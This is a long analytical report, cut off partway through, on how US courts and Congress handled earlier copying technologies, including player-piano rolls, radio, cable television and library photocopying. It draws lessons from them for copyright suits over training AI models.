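# How courts have treated new copying technologies, and what that predicts for AI liability

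## The question, and the copyright rules it turns on

Copyright gives the author of a book, song, film or other work the exclusive right, for a limited time, to copy it and to use it in certain other ways. In the United States, Congress writes the rules, usually with existing machines in mind. When someone sells a new machine or opens a new service that copies works more cheaply than before, copyright owners often sue, and a court has to apply the old rules to the new technology. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled on the perforated paper rolls used in player pianos. Suits over radio, cable television, photocopiers, video recorders, file-sharing programs and search engines followed.

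The latest defendants build generative AI. They train large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, on enormous collections of text, and assembling those collections means copying the works in them. Authors, publishers and record companies, most of whom had not given permission, have sued over that copying. If they won everything they asked for, a court could order a developer to pay for each work and perhaps to stop using the resulting models.

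Many people doubt that any court would do so, because they read history as showing that courts find a way to keep a copying technology once it is widely used. This report tests that claim. A technology is *entrenched* if it already has wide use, lawful users and investment behind it when a court rules on it. *Accommodation* is any result that lets the technology continue, whether free of charge, for a fee set by statute or agreement, or after a redesign.

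### Who makes the claim

Its best-known statement comes from Judge Sidney Thomas (2004), in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster Ltd*. Writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, he ruled for two companies that gave away file-sharing software, although their users were mostly swapping music and films illegally. He wrote that new technology always disrupts old markets, yet "time and market forces often provide equilibrium in balancing interests". His examples were the player piano, the copier, the tape recorder, the video recorder, the personal computer, the karaoke machine and the MP3 player. He concluded that courts should hesitate before restructuring liability law to fix one market's problems, because the new rule would reach far beyond that market and the job belongs to Congress.

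The passage is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Thomas said "often", and he credited the result to time and markets, not courts. His list was also drawn only from things that survived. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the decision the next year, on the theory that the companies had induced their users to infringe.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group that often goes to court over technology, counts generative AI as the latest in a line of "copyright panics" (EFF, 2026). The composer John Philip Sousa predicted in 1906 that the player piano and the gramophone would destroy composition, portrait painters feared the camera, and film studios in the 1980s compared the video recorder to a strangler. None of these fears came true. EFF made the legal case with Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry coalition,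 in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), which they filed as non-parties in a lawsuit over the Mosaic language models. They argued that Congress's slowness to react to inventions can be an advantage, since the early fears tend to be wrong.

EFF is an advocate here, and its examples support its argument less than they appear to. An invention's failure to destroy an art does not show what courts did about it. The camera is a poor precedent because painters' fear of losing sitters was never a copyright claim. EFF's point about exaggeration is fair, though, and it also applies to the file-sharing fight. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2004), the request that brought the *Grokster* case to the Supreme Court, Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer and the other owners warned that without liability "copyright will soon mean nothing on the Internet".

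Elliott Peters (2025), general counsel of a record label, reads the record just as hopefully as EFF but draws nearly the opposite lesson. *The Past is Prologue* opens with Thomas's passage and applies it to AI and music. It argues that disputes over new formats eventually settle because people love music and there is money in supplying it, and that copyright's function is to give owners a say in the terms. Peters thinks new machines survived because owners could threaten to sue and then sold a licence, whereas EFF thinks they survived because judges refused to extend copyright.

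The two readings may describe different kinds of case. In *Copyright and control over new technologies of dissemination* (2001), Jane Ginsburg proposed that the result depends on what the copyright owners want. Courts tend to find no infringement when owners try to eliminate a new way of distributing works and the court sees no harm to them from it. Courts and Congress are more sympathetic when owners want to take part in the new market and be paid. If Ginsburg is right, "courts keep the technology" is true but leaves open whether anyone has to pay the owners.

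Napster, the first mass file-sharing service, had tens of millions of users and closed in 2001 under a court order. Anyone who thinks popularity protects a technology has to explain why this happened. The explanation depends partly on the law and partly on how they define the technology.

### The exclusive rights, and who is liable

Two of the owner's rights matter most in these cases. The right of reproduction covers making copies. The right of public performance covers playing, showing or transmitting a work to the public, so a bar band that plays a song performs it without copying anything. A recorded song carries two separate copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording, and the owners are usually different companies. As Peters explains, Congress long gave recordings no performance right, reasoning that radio play sold records, and did not add one until 1995, for digital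 transmissions. Several of the older disputes depended on whether the new machine did anything these rights covered. If it did not, the owner lost and the defendant did not need a defence such as fair use.

*Direct liability* falls on whoever does the copying or performing, and *secondary liability* falls on someone else who is legally responsible for it, typically the company that makes the machine or runs the service. Copyright owners prefer to sue these companies because suing millions of users one by one is impractical. Judges developed two forms of secondary liability, which the Copyright Act does not expressly include.

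Vicarious liability requires that the defendant profit directly from the infringement and have the right and ability to supervise the infringer. Courts have traditionally held liable the owner of a dance hall, who can control what the band plays, but not an ordinary landlord, who has no such control over tenants.

The Ninth Circuit used to decide contributory liability by asking whether the defendant knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. In March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court required intent, in a case about an internet provider that kept serving customers accused of piracy. A copyright owner can now prove intent only by showing that the company induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. Two justices agreed with the result but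 objected that earlier cases had left room for other theories, such as aiding and abetting. Tyler Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, reads the majority as apparently discarding the knowledge-and-contribution test. An owner's past win under that test therefore may not reliably predict how a court would rule today.

The distinction also limits how far Thomas's passage applies to AI. He was warning against stretching *secondary* liability to reach toolmakers. A company that copies books to train a model makes the copies itself, so courts can reach it without stretching any theory of liability. Its main defense for that copying is fair use. Secondary liability becomes relevant when a user gets a model to produce infringing text or images.

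### Fair use

Fair use is a defence: it excuses copying that would otherwise infringe. Congress put it in the statute in 1976, after judges had applied it for more than a century, and listed four factors, which a casebook chapter, CALI's *Fair Use*, reproduces:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
2. the kind of work copied, for instance whether it is factual or creative;
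3. how much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was to the whole;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Suppose a newspaper critic quotes three paragraphs of a new novel in a review. This is fair use. The purpose is criticism, which favours the critic even though the newspaper is sold for profit. The novel is highly creative, which weighs against the critic, but three paragraphs are a tiny part of the book. A negative review may reduce sales by persuading readers not to buy the novel, but nobody will read the review as a substitute for it. If the newspaper printed the entire novel beside the review, the third and fourth factors would weigh heavily against fair use, and the defence would almost certainly fail.

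Judges weigh the four factors together rather than counting them. The University of Virginia Library, summarising scholarship on the decisions, says that most depend on whether the use had a "transformative" purpose and whether the user took an amount appropriate to that purpose. The word "transformative" does not appear in the four factors, but the Supreme Court made it central in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994) and narrowed it in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023).

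*Campbell* concerned the rap group 2 Live Crew, who had recorded a bawdy parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" after the publisher refused them a licence. An appeals court had held that the song's commercial purpose made it presumptively unfair. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It borrowed the idea of transformative use from an article by a federal judge, Pierre Leval, and asked whether the new work merely replaces the original or adds something, with a further purpose or different character. The more transformative the work, the less its commercial nature counts against it. The Court also held that copyright recognises the harm a parody does by taking the original's customers as a replacement, but not the harm it does by reducing demand through ridicule. It sent the case back to the lower courts because neither side had offered evidence on the market for ordinary rap versions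 of the song.

Lower courts then extended "transformative" to unaltered copies that served a new function, such as those a search engine makes to build its index. This extension is valuable to technology companies because a firm that copies millions of whole works for profit can still win on the first factor if it uses them for something their authors did not.

In *Warhol*, seven justices held that giving a work a new meaning does not by itself settle the first factor. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to let an artist base one illustration on her portrait of the musician Prince. The artist, Andy Warhol, made a whole series from it. When Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed another image from the series to the magazine's parent company for $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning.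 The majority looked at the particular use in dispute, licensing a picture to illustrate a magazine story about Prince, and found that it was commercial and had substantially the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph. They expressed no view on Warhol's making of the series or on its display in a museum.

A court must now judge each use separately, so a developer might have a good defence for training a model and a poor one for selling what it produces. A use's purpose is also now more closely tied to whether it substitutes for the original in the market, because uses that share a purpose tend to compete. In *Fair Use Defenses in Disruptive Technology Cases*, Pamela Samuelson reviewed disputes since the 1970s over photocopying, home taping and search tools, and she expects the fourth factor to decide the AI suits. The most contested argument about that factor is market dilution, the theory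 that AI output harms a work's market by flooding it with competing works, even when no output copies that work. EFF replies that competition without infringement does not violate copyright.

### What a winning owner can get

A court can issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. It can award the copyright owner's actual losses and the infringer's profits from the infringement. The owner may instead choose statutory damages, a sum for each infringed work within a range set by Congress, without having to prove loss. The court can also have infringing copies, and the articles used to make them, impounded or destroyed. It can make the loser pay the winner's costs and legal fees.

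Congress can also create a compulsory licence, which lets anyone who pays a set fee use a work without the owner's consent. Linford (2016) discusses a proposal to apply such licences to new technologies generally, and places them midway between fair use, where the copier pays nothing, and an injunction that ends the business.

### Three outcomes

For each case, we need to record what the court held, what happened to the company sued, and what happened to the technology. Almost any combination of these outcomes is possible, so it is too coarse to say only that the technology or the copyright owners won.

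File sharing shows the widest gap between winning lawsuits and removing a technology. Rebecca Giblin found in *Physical World Assumptions and Software World Realities* (2011) that copyright owners had won every major American suit against the makers of file-sharing software, and that by 2005 Napster and four of its successors had effectively left the market. Yet by 2007 more of these programs were available than ever. Napster's closure strongly suggests that courts can shut down a popular company, but it is rather weak evidence that they can end the kind of file sharing the company offered.

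A company can also win in court and still go bankrupt. Universal Music sued Veoh, a video-sharing site, in 2007. Veoh won, and an appeals court upheld the victory in 2011, but by then the company had been through bankruptcy, so the judgment alone doesn't show how it fared.

Some disputes over new copying technologies end without a court ruling. Peters describes one over digital audio tape, which Sony introduced in 1987 and which let people make perfect copies of recordings at home. In 1989, electronics firms and record companies agreed that the recorders would carry a circuit that allowed copies of an original but not copies of those copies, and that the record companies would ask Congress for a royalty. Songwriters and music publishers, who had been left out of the agreement, sued Sony to stop it selling the recorders. They settled, and all sides backed what became the Audio Home Recording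 Act of 1992. The Act required the circuit, put a royalty on recorders and blank media, and protected home copying from lawsuits. No court decided the songwriters' and publishers' claim, and Sony could keep selling the recorders with the circuit and the royalty.

Digital tape nevertheless never caught on with home listeners, and in 1999 the Ninth Circuit held that an early portable MP3 player fell outside the Act. A technology can be legal and still fail commercially, so one that fades because something better came along does not count as one that a court stopped. To refute the claim under test, a court ruling would have to have ended the use of an entrenched technology, not just stopped the firm selling it.

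## Player pianos, radio and cable television

The player piano was already in wide use when a dispute over it reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908). A roll of perforated paper moves over a row of ducts in the instrument, and each hole lets air into a duct to sound a note. According to the Court's opinion, Americans had between 70,000 and 75,000 of these instruments in use in 1902, and manufacturers made between 1 million and 1.5 million rolls that year. Manufacturers could cut rolls from copyrighted songs without the composers' permission because a federal court had held in 1888 that this did not infringe copyright.

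### A roll that nobody could read

The music publisher White-Smith owned the songs "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe" and sued the Apollo Company for selling piano rolls that played them. White-Smith's lawyers argued that a composer's creation is an order of notes, and that Apollo's own witnesses admitted copying that order. Apollo's lawyers replied that American copyright exists only by statute, so it covers only what Congress has included. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Apollo without a dissent.

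Justice William Day, who wrote the opinion, began with the statute. It required copyright owners to deposit two copies with the Librarian of Congress and to put a notice on the copies they published. An infringer forfeited every infringing sheet, plus a dollar for each one. Because these rules concern physical objects, Day inferred that Congress had not protected melodies in the abstract. He then adopted an expert's definition of a copy of a musical composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". Most of the testimony was that even the rolls' makers could not read a tune from the holes, though a few witnesses thought it might be possible with great skill and patience. Day concluded that a roll was part of a machine and not a copy.

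Day also relied on Congress's inaction. American and English courts had consistently ruled that rolls and phonograph cylinders did not infringe, and Congress had since amended the copyright law several times without changing that result. Day admitted that manufacturers were using music without paying for it, but he thought that was a matter for the legislature.

The holding depends on the meaning of "copy", not on the popularity of the player piano. Day did call the property interests large. He also observed that if rolls were copies, then music boxes and phonograph records were copies too, and he doubted that Congress had meant to let copyright owners suppress them all by injunction. He came no closer than that to protecting a technology because people were using it. Apollo's lawyers went further, arguing that the earlier decisions had created a rule of business that manufacturers were entitled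 to rely on, but Day did not accept that those decisions bound the Court.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes concurred because of the earlier decisions, but he thought the result gave copyright too little scope. In his view, a composer creates a particular arrangement of sounds, so anything that mechanically reproduces that arrangement should count as a copy. If the statute was too narrow for that, he wrote, Congress should pass another. Lind and Holz (2026), in *From Player Piano to Generative AI*, also think the courts made a mistake, by treating rolls and records as mere machinery rather than as a new way of fixing human expression. They argue that this error encouraged piracy, and they want Congress and the courts to avoid repeating it with AI training.

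Courts cannot repeat one part of the mistake in the piano roll case, if it was one, because the Copyright Act of 1976 defines copies to include objects that people can read only with the aid of a machine. An AI developer therefore cannot use Apollo's defence, even though a data set on a disk is as unreadable to the naked eye as a piano roll.

### The two-cent licence

The Aeolian Company, a maker of player pianos, paid for the sheet-music publishers' side of the lawsuit, according to *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018), from the legal-history blog Mostly IP History. Aeolian's predecessor had paid songwriters for the use of their songs as early as 1882, when no court had required it. In 1902 Aeolian signed contracts with many of the large music publishers for the right to make rolls of their songs, in case a court decided that such a right existed. It also agreed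 to fund the suit that might establish the right. Nathan Burkan, a lawyer who wrote a pamphlet on Aeolian's behalf, said the company had spent $50,000 on legal fees.

The scheme came out while Congress was revising the copyright law. In *The House Report 1 on the Copyright Act of 1909* (1909), the House Committee on Patents described contracts between an unnamed leading manufacturer and more than 80 publishers. The contracts covered all the music that a publisher owned or might later acquire, and they ran for at least 35 years. The committee had at first meant to give composers full control over mechanical reproduction, but changed its mind because one company could then buy up the popular songs and monopolise the machines that played them. Burkan denied that Aeolian could do this, since it had not signed every publisher and its contracts left out sound recordings. But Mostly IP History observes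 that his pamphlet leaves the impression that Aeolian would at least have dominated the player-piano market.

The committee's remedy was a compulsory licence, which the U.S. Congress adopted in the *1909 Copyright Act*, about a year after the ruling. The owner of a song could still keep it off every roll and record. But once the owner put the song on a roll or record, or let anyone else do so, any other manufacturer could do the same for two cents per roll or record made. If a composer let Aeolian cut a roll of a new waltz, for example, Apollo could cut its own at that rate without asking. The composer could demand monthly reports from Apollo but could not sell Aeolian an exclusive right.

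At two cents a roll, royalties on the 1902 output would have come to between $20,000 and $30,000 a year even if every roll had carried a copyrighted song, which is less than Aeolian spent on lawyers. The actual total was probably larger, because the market was growing and the licence also covered phonograph records. Aeolian had been trying to buy control of the market, but Congress instead gave composers a modest fee from every company that used their songs.

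Composers still gained from the Act, since the Supreme Court had just held that they had no right to any payment. The House Committee on Patents used this point to answer critics who thought a compulsory licence unconstitutional. It reasoned that Congress could not take away existing rights but could attach conditions to the new right it was creating.

The player piano therefore survived both a ruling in its favour and a statute that made its manufacturers pay. It would probably have survived a win for White-Smith too, with Aeolian selling most of the rolls, because Aeolian paid for the lawsuit and had no wish to get rid of player pianos.

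### Broadcasters lose in court

Composers had a better claim against radio than against player pianos. Under the 1909 Act, they controlled public performance of their music for profit. That right did not depend on anyone making a copy, so it did not matter whether a copy could be read. The dispute was over whether radio stations performed music "publicly" and "for profit".

L. Bamberger & Co., a department store in Newark, ran the radio station WOR and broadcast the song "Mother Machree" without a licence. The store argued that it made no profit because listeners paid nothing. In *M. Witmark & Sons v. L. Bamberger & Co.* (1923), Judge Lynch of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey asked why a shop would spend thousands of dollars on a broadcasting station. Bamberger sold radio sets, charged the station to general business expenses, and opened and closed its programmes with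 the slogan "One of America's Great Stores". Lynch followed a Supreme Court ruling about a restaurant with a singer, in which Holmes had reasoned that diners pay for the music in the price of the food. Under that ruling, a performance is for profit if its purpose is profit, even if the music makes no money.

The store also argued that it was giving the song free advertising. Lynch thought this was probably true and expected broadcasts to increase sheet music sales, but held that the copyright owner was entitled to choose how to advertise. He ruled for the publisher and withheld the injunction until a higher court could review his decision.

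The next year, Judge Smith Hickenlooper in Cincinnati ruled the opposite way. Radio Digest's *Court Gives Right to Use Music Free* (1924) reported a "broadcast victory" after he dismissed a suit over the song "Dreamy Melody". He reasoned that singing in the seclusion of a studio is not a public performance. Broadcasters were also asking Congress for an exemption, but the bills died in committee, according to The Film Daily (1925). The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed Hickenlooper in April 1925. In *Jerome H. Remick & Co. v. American Automobile Accessories Co* (1925), Judge Mack wrote that a performance is no less public because each listener enjoys it alone at home, and that radio reaches more people at once than any other kind of performance.

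Mack also addressed the argument that Congress had not had radio in mind in 1909. He answered that courts may apply a statute to a later invention that fairly falls within its terms. Courts had already held, under statutes older than photography, that a photograph could infringe the copyright in an engraving. He thought *White-Smith* irrelevant because that case concerned copying, not performance.

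In *Buck v. Jewell-LaSalle Realty Co.* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the principle beyond broadcasters. A Kansas City hotel used a master radio wired to loudspeakers and headphones in its public and private rooms to play a local station, which was broadcasting a copyrighted song without a licence. Justice Louis Brandeis, writing for a unanimous Court, held that the hotel was performing the song. He reasoned that a receiver reproduces the song because it turns inaudible radio waves back into sound, rather than letting people hear the distant studio directly. For the guests, the result was much the same as if the hotel had hired an orchestra. Brandeis added that the technology's novelty did not reduce the courts' duty to protect the composer's monopoly.

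The *Buck* ruling doesn't fit well with the theory that judges are lenient toward whatever is popular. The judges in Newark and Cincinnati were dealing with a young industry, since the first commercial station had opened only in 1920. By 1931 radio was becoming a mass medium, but the justices ruled for the composers. They left open the possibility that the hotel might have had an implied licence if the station had held a licence.

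### One licence for all the music

These rulings could have ruined radio if each station had needed a separate agreement for each song. Instead a station could buy one licence from the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP), which songwriters and publishers had founded in 1914 to collect fees for public performances. The Department of Justice (2016), in a statement on its review of the system, explains that songwriters and publishers give such a body the right to license their songs. The body sells a single *blanket licence* to the whole collection and divides the money among its members. The licensee may play any song in the collection at any time without negotiating, and the price does not depend on which songs it plays or how often. A licence that covers many owners' works is called a collective licence.

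ASCAP charged broadcasters a share of their advertising income. According to WorldHistory.us, this was 3 percent in the early 1930s, after the broadcasters had again failed to get an exemption from Congress, and 5 percent from 1935. When ASCAP then asked for 7.5 percent, the broadcasters set up their own licensing body, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), which opened on April 1, 1940. According to Broadcasting (1950), the industry's magazine, the head of the broadcasters' association traveled 25,000 miles to sign up stations.

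The networks played no ASCAP songs from January 1 until October 29, 1941, according to *1941 ASCAP Boycott* (2015). They relied on other music, including BMI's. Radio World's *This Boycott Changed American Music* reports that listeners enjoyed hearing genres that were new to them. ASCAP gave in and accepted 2.75 percent of net sales of air time for network programmes and 2.25 percent for local ones, roughly half its old rate. The University of Oregon's *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes*, a textbook chapter, calls this a huge success for the boycott and for BMI.

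The broadcasters lost every important court case but won their dispute with ASCAP over price. The judgments required radio stations to pay someone for copyrighted music but did not set the price, and ASCAP's price fell once stations could fill their schedules without its music.

The federal government also applied pressure by suing both ASCAP and BMI in 1941. A blanket licence puts thousands of songs that would otherwise compete on sale at one price, the sort of thing that antitrust law, which targets monopolies and price-fixing, exists to prevent. Both organisations signed consent decrees, which are settlements that a court enforces. ASCAP agreed to offer stations a choice between a blanket licence and one that covered individual programmes or songs. The decrees in force when the Department of Justice reviewed them also let a judge set the fee if a licensee and a licensing body could not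 agree.

Courts kept the blanket licence because it gave users immediate access to more music than any individual owner could offer. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that it was not automatically illegal price-fixing. ASCAP and BMI still license about 90 percent of the market for public performance, according to Delrahim, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. Broadcasters' figures in Next TV's *It's Official* show that radio stations pay songwriters and publishers $350 million a year and television stations another $150 million.

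### Cable operators as viewers

Cable television began as a way to get better reception. In hilly country a rooftop aerial might pick up only one or two stations, so a business would put a tall antenna on a hill, amplify the signals and send them by cable to people's houses for a monthly fee. This was usually called community antenna television. The operators chose which stations to carry but did not pay the owners of the programmes.

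Fortnightly Corporation ran cable television systems in Clarksburg and Fairmont, West Virginia, and charged $3.75 to $5 a month. In 1960, when the dispute began, most occupied homes in both places subscribed, about 7,900 of 11,442 in the Clarksburg area and about 5,100 of 9,079 in Fairmont. The systems carried five stations from cities 52 to 82 miles away. United Artists Television had licensed its films to those stations, and some of the licenses expressly prohibited cable systems from carrying them. It sued Fortnightly for performing the films without permission.

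The lower courts found infringement based on how much the cable company had done to bring the film to the viewer. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Fortnightly Corp. v. United Artists Television, Inc.* (1968), by five votes to one, with three justices not taking part. Justice Potter Stewart thought the lower courts' test would catch too many people, including a landlord who puts up a shared antenna and everybody who makes or sells television sets. He looked instead at the functions of broadcasters and viewers. Broadcasters choose programmes, obtain them and send them out to the public, while viewers provide equipment to receive them. "Broadcasters perform," he wrote. "Viewers do not perform." A householder who built an antenna on a hill and ran a wire home would not be performing, nor would a group of neighbours who shared the cost. Stewart saw no difference when a business owned the antenna,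 so he classed cable companies with viewers.

The government's lawyer had suggested a compromise that would treat cable systems as performers but give them an implied licence to carry stations within normal range. Stewart declined, saying that job belonged to Congress.

Justice Abe Fortas, the lone dissenter, agreed that the old law fitted cable badly and wrote that using it was "like trying to repair a television set with a mallet". He therefore wanted the Court to disturb as little as possible until Congress acted, which meant following *Buck*. Like the cable company, the Kansas City hotel in that case had received a broadcast and sent it by wire to people who might not otherwise have heard it. Stewart had limited *Buck* to its own facts, which included an unlicensed station. Fortas could not see how the meaning of "perform" could depend on whether the original broadcaster had a licence.

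He also thought the test of function was too broad. A television camera filming a play does the same job as an audience member's eye, yet nobody would say televising the play is merely watching it. And a cable system that carried a station far beyond its natural range did something no viewer's antenna could do.

Six years later the Court had to decide about that kind of system. Teleprompter and its affiliates brought in some stations from more than 450 miles away. In Farmington, New Mexico, subscribers could watch a Los Angeles station 600 miles away, although 113 other stations were as close or closer. Some systems now also made their own programmes and sold advertising. An appeals court held that a cable operator performs when it brings in "distant" signals, meaning those no local antenna could receive. The Supreme Court rejected that distinction by six votes to three in *Teleprompter Corp.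 v. CBS* (1974). Stewart, who again wrote the Court's opinion, reasoned that distance made an antenna more expensive but did not change its function, and that an operator that chose a station still did not choose the programmes. He thought the new programmes and advertisements were irrelevant because they did not involve the plaintiffs' works.

The owners' economic argument was more serious. Producers sell a programme first to a network and later to local stations elsewhere for reruns, which are worth less if cable has already shown the programme there. Stewart replied that advertisers pay for television by audience size, so stations that gained viewers through cable could pay producers more. The appeals court had doubted this, because a Los Angeles car dealer gains nothing from viewers in New Mexico and nobody had offered evidence that advertisers would pay extra for them. Stewart conceded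 that the facts were unresolved but said they had very little bearing on whether a cable system "performs". If the case had been about fair use, the effect on the market would have been one of the main questions.

Justice William Douglas, joined by Chief Justice Warren Burger, called the practice theft and piracy. He argued that a company that built a tower in one market, carried the programmes into another and sold advertising there was for all practical purposes a broadcaster, and that the ruling nullified the Copyright Act for cable. Justice Harry Blackmun said he would have joined Fortas's dissent in 1968. Since *Fortnightly* was now the law, he would have confined it to its facts and accepted the appeals court's distinction.

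The dissenters' argument about distant signals seems stronger, since no household could have done what Teleprompter did. The majority was more convincing about the original West Virginia systems, which mainly improved reception from stations in neighbouring cities. But once the justices had made the antenna's function the test, it was hard to say at what distance that function changed.

In 1975 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to radio in *Twentieth Century Music v. Aiken*, holding that a business that played the radio on its premises was not performing the songs. The justices thought a contrary ruling would be impossible to enforce and unfair to the business, which could avoid infringing only by keeping the radio off.

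### Congress reverses the cable rulings

Cable had meanwhile grown quickly, and in 1972 Burger had written of its "almost explosive development". Congress had been working on a new copyright law since 1955, and cable was one of the subjects delaying it. In 1967 the House of Representatives removed a detailed cable provision from its bill, partly because another committee claimed jurisdiction over the subject. In January 1974 a committee of President Nixon's cabinet proposed that programme suppliers who leased cable channels should negotiate for rights like everyone else, but that cable operators relaying broadcasts should get a blanket licence by statute.

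In the Copyright Act of 1976, Congress redefined performance to include relaying a broadcast, which reversed both cable decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court later said in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), a case about streaming television, that this was one of the Act's primary purposes. The Act also gave cable systems a compulsory licence, which let an operator carry broadcast stations without the programme owners' permission, provided it filed reports and paid a fee. Congress fixed the fee, mainly as a percentage of what subscribers paid the operator, and the Copyright Office would collect it for the owners.

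Copyright owners went unpaid for the sixteen years between the start of the *Fortnightly* dispute and the new Act, whereas the two-cent licence came about one year after *White-Smith*. In those sixteen years, cable companies could build their businesses without paying copyright fees, and they could then bargain as an established industry.

### Three routes to payment

| Technology | What the courts held | How owners got their money | Who set the price |
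|---|---|---|---|
| Piano rolls | A roll is not a copy (1908) | Compulsory licence (1909) | Congress, at two cents a roll |
| Radio | A broadcast is a public performance for profit (1923 and 1925) | Collective licences from ASCAP and later BMI | Bargaining, under antitrust decrees from 1941 |
| Cable | Relaying a broadcast is not a performance (1968 and 1974) | Compulsory licence (1976) | Congress, mainly as a share of receipts |

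All three technologies survived, though courts ruled for only two of them. Brad Greenberg, then a lawyer at the U.S. Copyright Office, drew an optimistic conclusion from this history, that copyrighted works and new technology tend to come out stronger together. That is true of these cases, but they were not a severe test, because a ruling against a technology is much less dangerous to it when the winner wants customers. ASCAP needed radio stations to stay open so that it could collect a share of their advertising income, and Aeolian was itself in the player-piano business. Cable is the least clear case, because United Artists had sometimes forbidden cable carriage outright and broadcasters saw cable as competition.

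How widely a technology was used does not explain who won either. Piano rolls and cable were in wide use when the companies behind them won, and radio was only a few years old when broadcasters first lost, but a hotel lost on the same principle in 1931, when radio was far better established. The wording of the statute is a better explanation. Broadcasting a song to the public fitted the ordinary meaning of performing it, while a paper roll did not look like a copy and an antenna did not look like a performer.

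That makes radio the closest of the three to AI training. Apollo and the cable companies won by showing they had done nothing the copyright owner had a right to control. An AI developer has to rely on fair use instead, which the broadcasters in these cases did not raise. If that defence fails, the developer needs a licence, roughly as Bamberger did in 1923.

It is less certain whether AI companies would get licences through a statute or by bargaining with copyright owners. Congress created compulsory licences for player pianos and cable television after owners lost in court, and left radio to private bargaining after owners won. Two statutes are weak evidence of a pattern, but the owners' incentives give a reason to expect one. In 1909 and 1976, court rulings had left owners without a fee, so even a licence they could not refuse was an improvement. Owners who had just won in court would lose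 the right to refuse, and would presumably lobby against a compulsory licence.

Radio also suggests that a negotiated price would depend on how well buyers could do without the seller's work. ASCAP controlled most of the popular songs and still had to accept about half its old rate, because listeners had put up with other music for ten months. AI developers would have similar leverage if they could train good models on text that was out of copyright or that other owners would license cheaply, and much less if they could not.

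## Photocopying in libraries, companies and copy shops

The argument that had protected piano-roll makers was of little use to the libraries, companies and copy shops that publishers sued over photocopying, because anyone can read a photocopy. They relied mainly on fair use instead. The first court to rule on that defence accepted it in 1973, but three other courts rejected it between 1991 and 1996, although the copying machines were much the same.

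### A publisher sues two government libraries

In February 1968, Williams & Wilkins, a family-owned Baltimore publisher of 37 medical journals, sued the federal government because two government libraries had photocopied eight of its articles. One library served researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research body. The other, the National Library of Medicine, supplied libraries all over the country. According to the National Library of Medicine's *NLM in '68* (2018), the publisher's lawyer, Alan Latman, had written the Copyright Office's study of fair use.

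The eight articles were a tiny sample of the libraries' copying. According to the findings in the U.S. Court of Claims' *Williams & Wilkins Company v. The United States* (1973), the NIH library filled 85,744 photocopying requests in 1970, or about 930,000 pages. The National Library of Medicine filled about 120,000 in 1968, or roughly 1.2 million pages. NIH budgeted about as much for photocopying as for buying journals, and it subscribed to two copies of each of the four journals in the suit. Both libraries normally allowed one copy of one article per request, up to about 50 pages. But the National Library of Medicine would send the same article to any number of libraries, one after another, and about 12 percent of its requests came from private or commercial organisations, particularly drug companies. It provided the copies free and did not ask for them back.

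Williams & Wilkins wanted a royalty of two cents a page, not an end to the copying. In 1967 the National Library of Medicine stopped copying the publisher's journals for a month, then resumed and kept count for 90 days. The royalty for those 90 days would have been between $250 and $300, which the library's director called a "surprisingly small sum". That is a little over $1,000 a year, when the library's whole interlibrary loan service had a budget of $166,152, though the cost of calculating the royalty might have exceeded the royalty.

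James Davis, the trial judge, ruled for the publisher in February 1972. He reasoned that the photocopies were exact duplicates, served the same purpose as the originals and went to the very people who might otherwise subscribe. Making copies one at a time did not help the libraries' case, because they copied the same articles repeatedly. He thought they could calculate a royalty from the request slips they already kept, and he compared this to ASCAP's licences for music. Time's *Copying v. Copyright* reported that the publisher then offered to accept either a fee based on the number of pages it published each year or five cents for each page copied. The government refused both and took the case to the full court.

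### Reversal by one vote

The Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the federal government, reversed the ruling in 1973 by four votes to three. A different Judge Davis, Oscar Davis, wrote for the majority. He concluded that the publisher had not proved substantial harm, that medical research would suffer if the copying stopped, and that Congress should settle the matter.

The government's figures showed that subscriptions to *Medicine* had risen from about 2,800 in 1959 to about 5,400 in 1969, and those to *Gastroenterology* from about 4,100 to 7,000. The publisher had produced no figures on harm, and its chairman relied on "general business common sense" to argue that photocopying must reduce its sales. The majority thought that researchers who could not get photocopies would mostly take notes, wait for the library's copy or read less, which would hurt science without helping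 the publisher. Chief Judge Wilson Cowen, dissenting, answered that the company's share of the profits from each journal was at most about $7,000 a year, so losing even a few subscribers could hurt it badly.

The majority also came closer to protecting a practice because it was established than the Supreme Court had in the piano-roll case. The Library of Congress had let readers photograph copyrighted articles since at least 1908. In 1935 book publishers and libraries made a "gentlemen's agreement" that allowed single copies for scholars, and publishers hardly complained until cheap copying machines spread around 1960. In 1965 Congress authorised grants to medical libraries for copying equipment. Not all the history helped the government, because in a 1966 handbook federal officials counted about 55,000 copying machines in government offices and warned staff not to copy copyrighted work without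 permission.

The ruling relied mainly on the fear of harm to medicine, which was also the easiest part to attack. Everyone agreed that research would suffer if the copying stopped, but the court had no power to stop it. The statute that allowed copyright suits against the government provided only for money, and Williams & Wilkins wanted only money. The majority replied that a finding of infringement would let publishers seek injunctions against libraries outside the government. Because the court could not order owners to grant licences, it saw only two options, "thumb's up or thumb's down".

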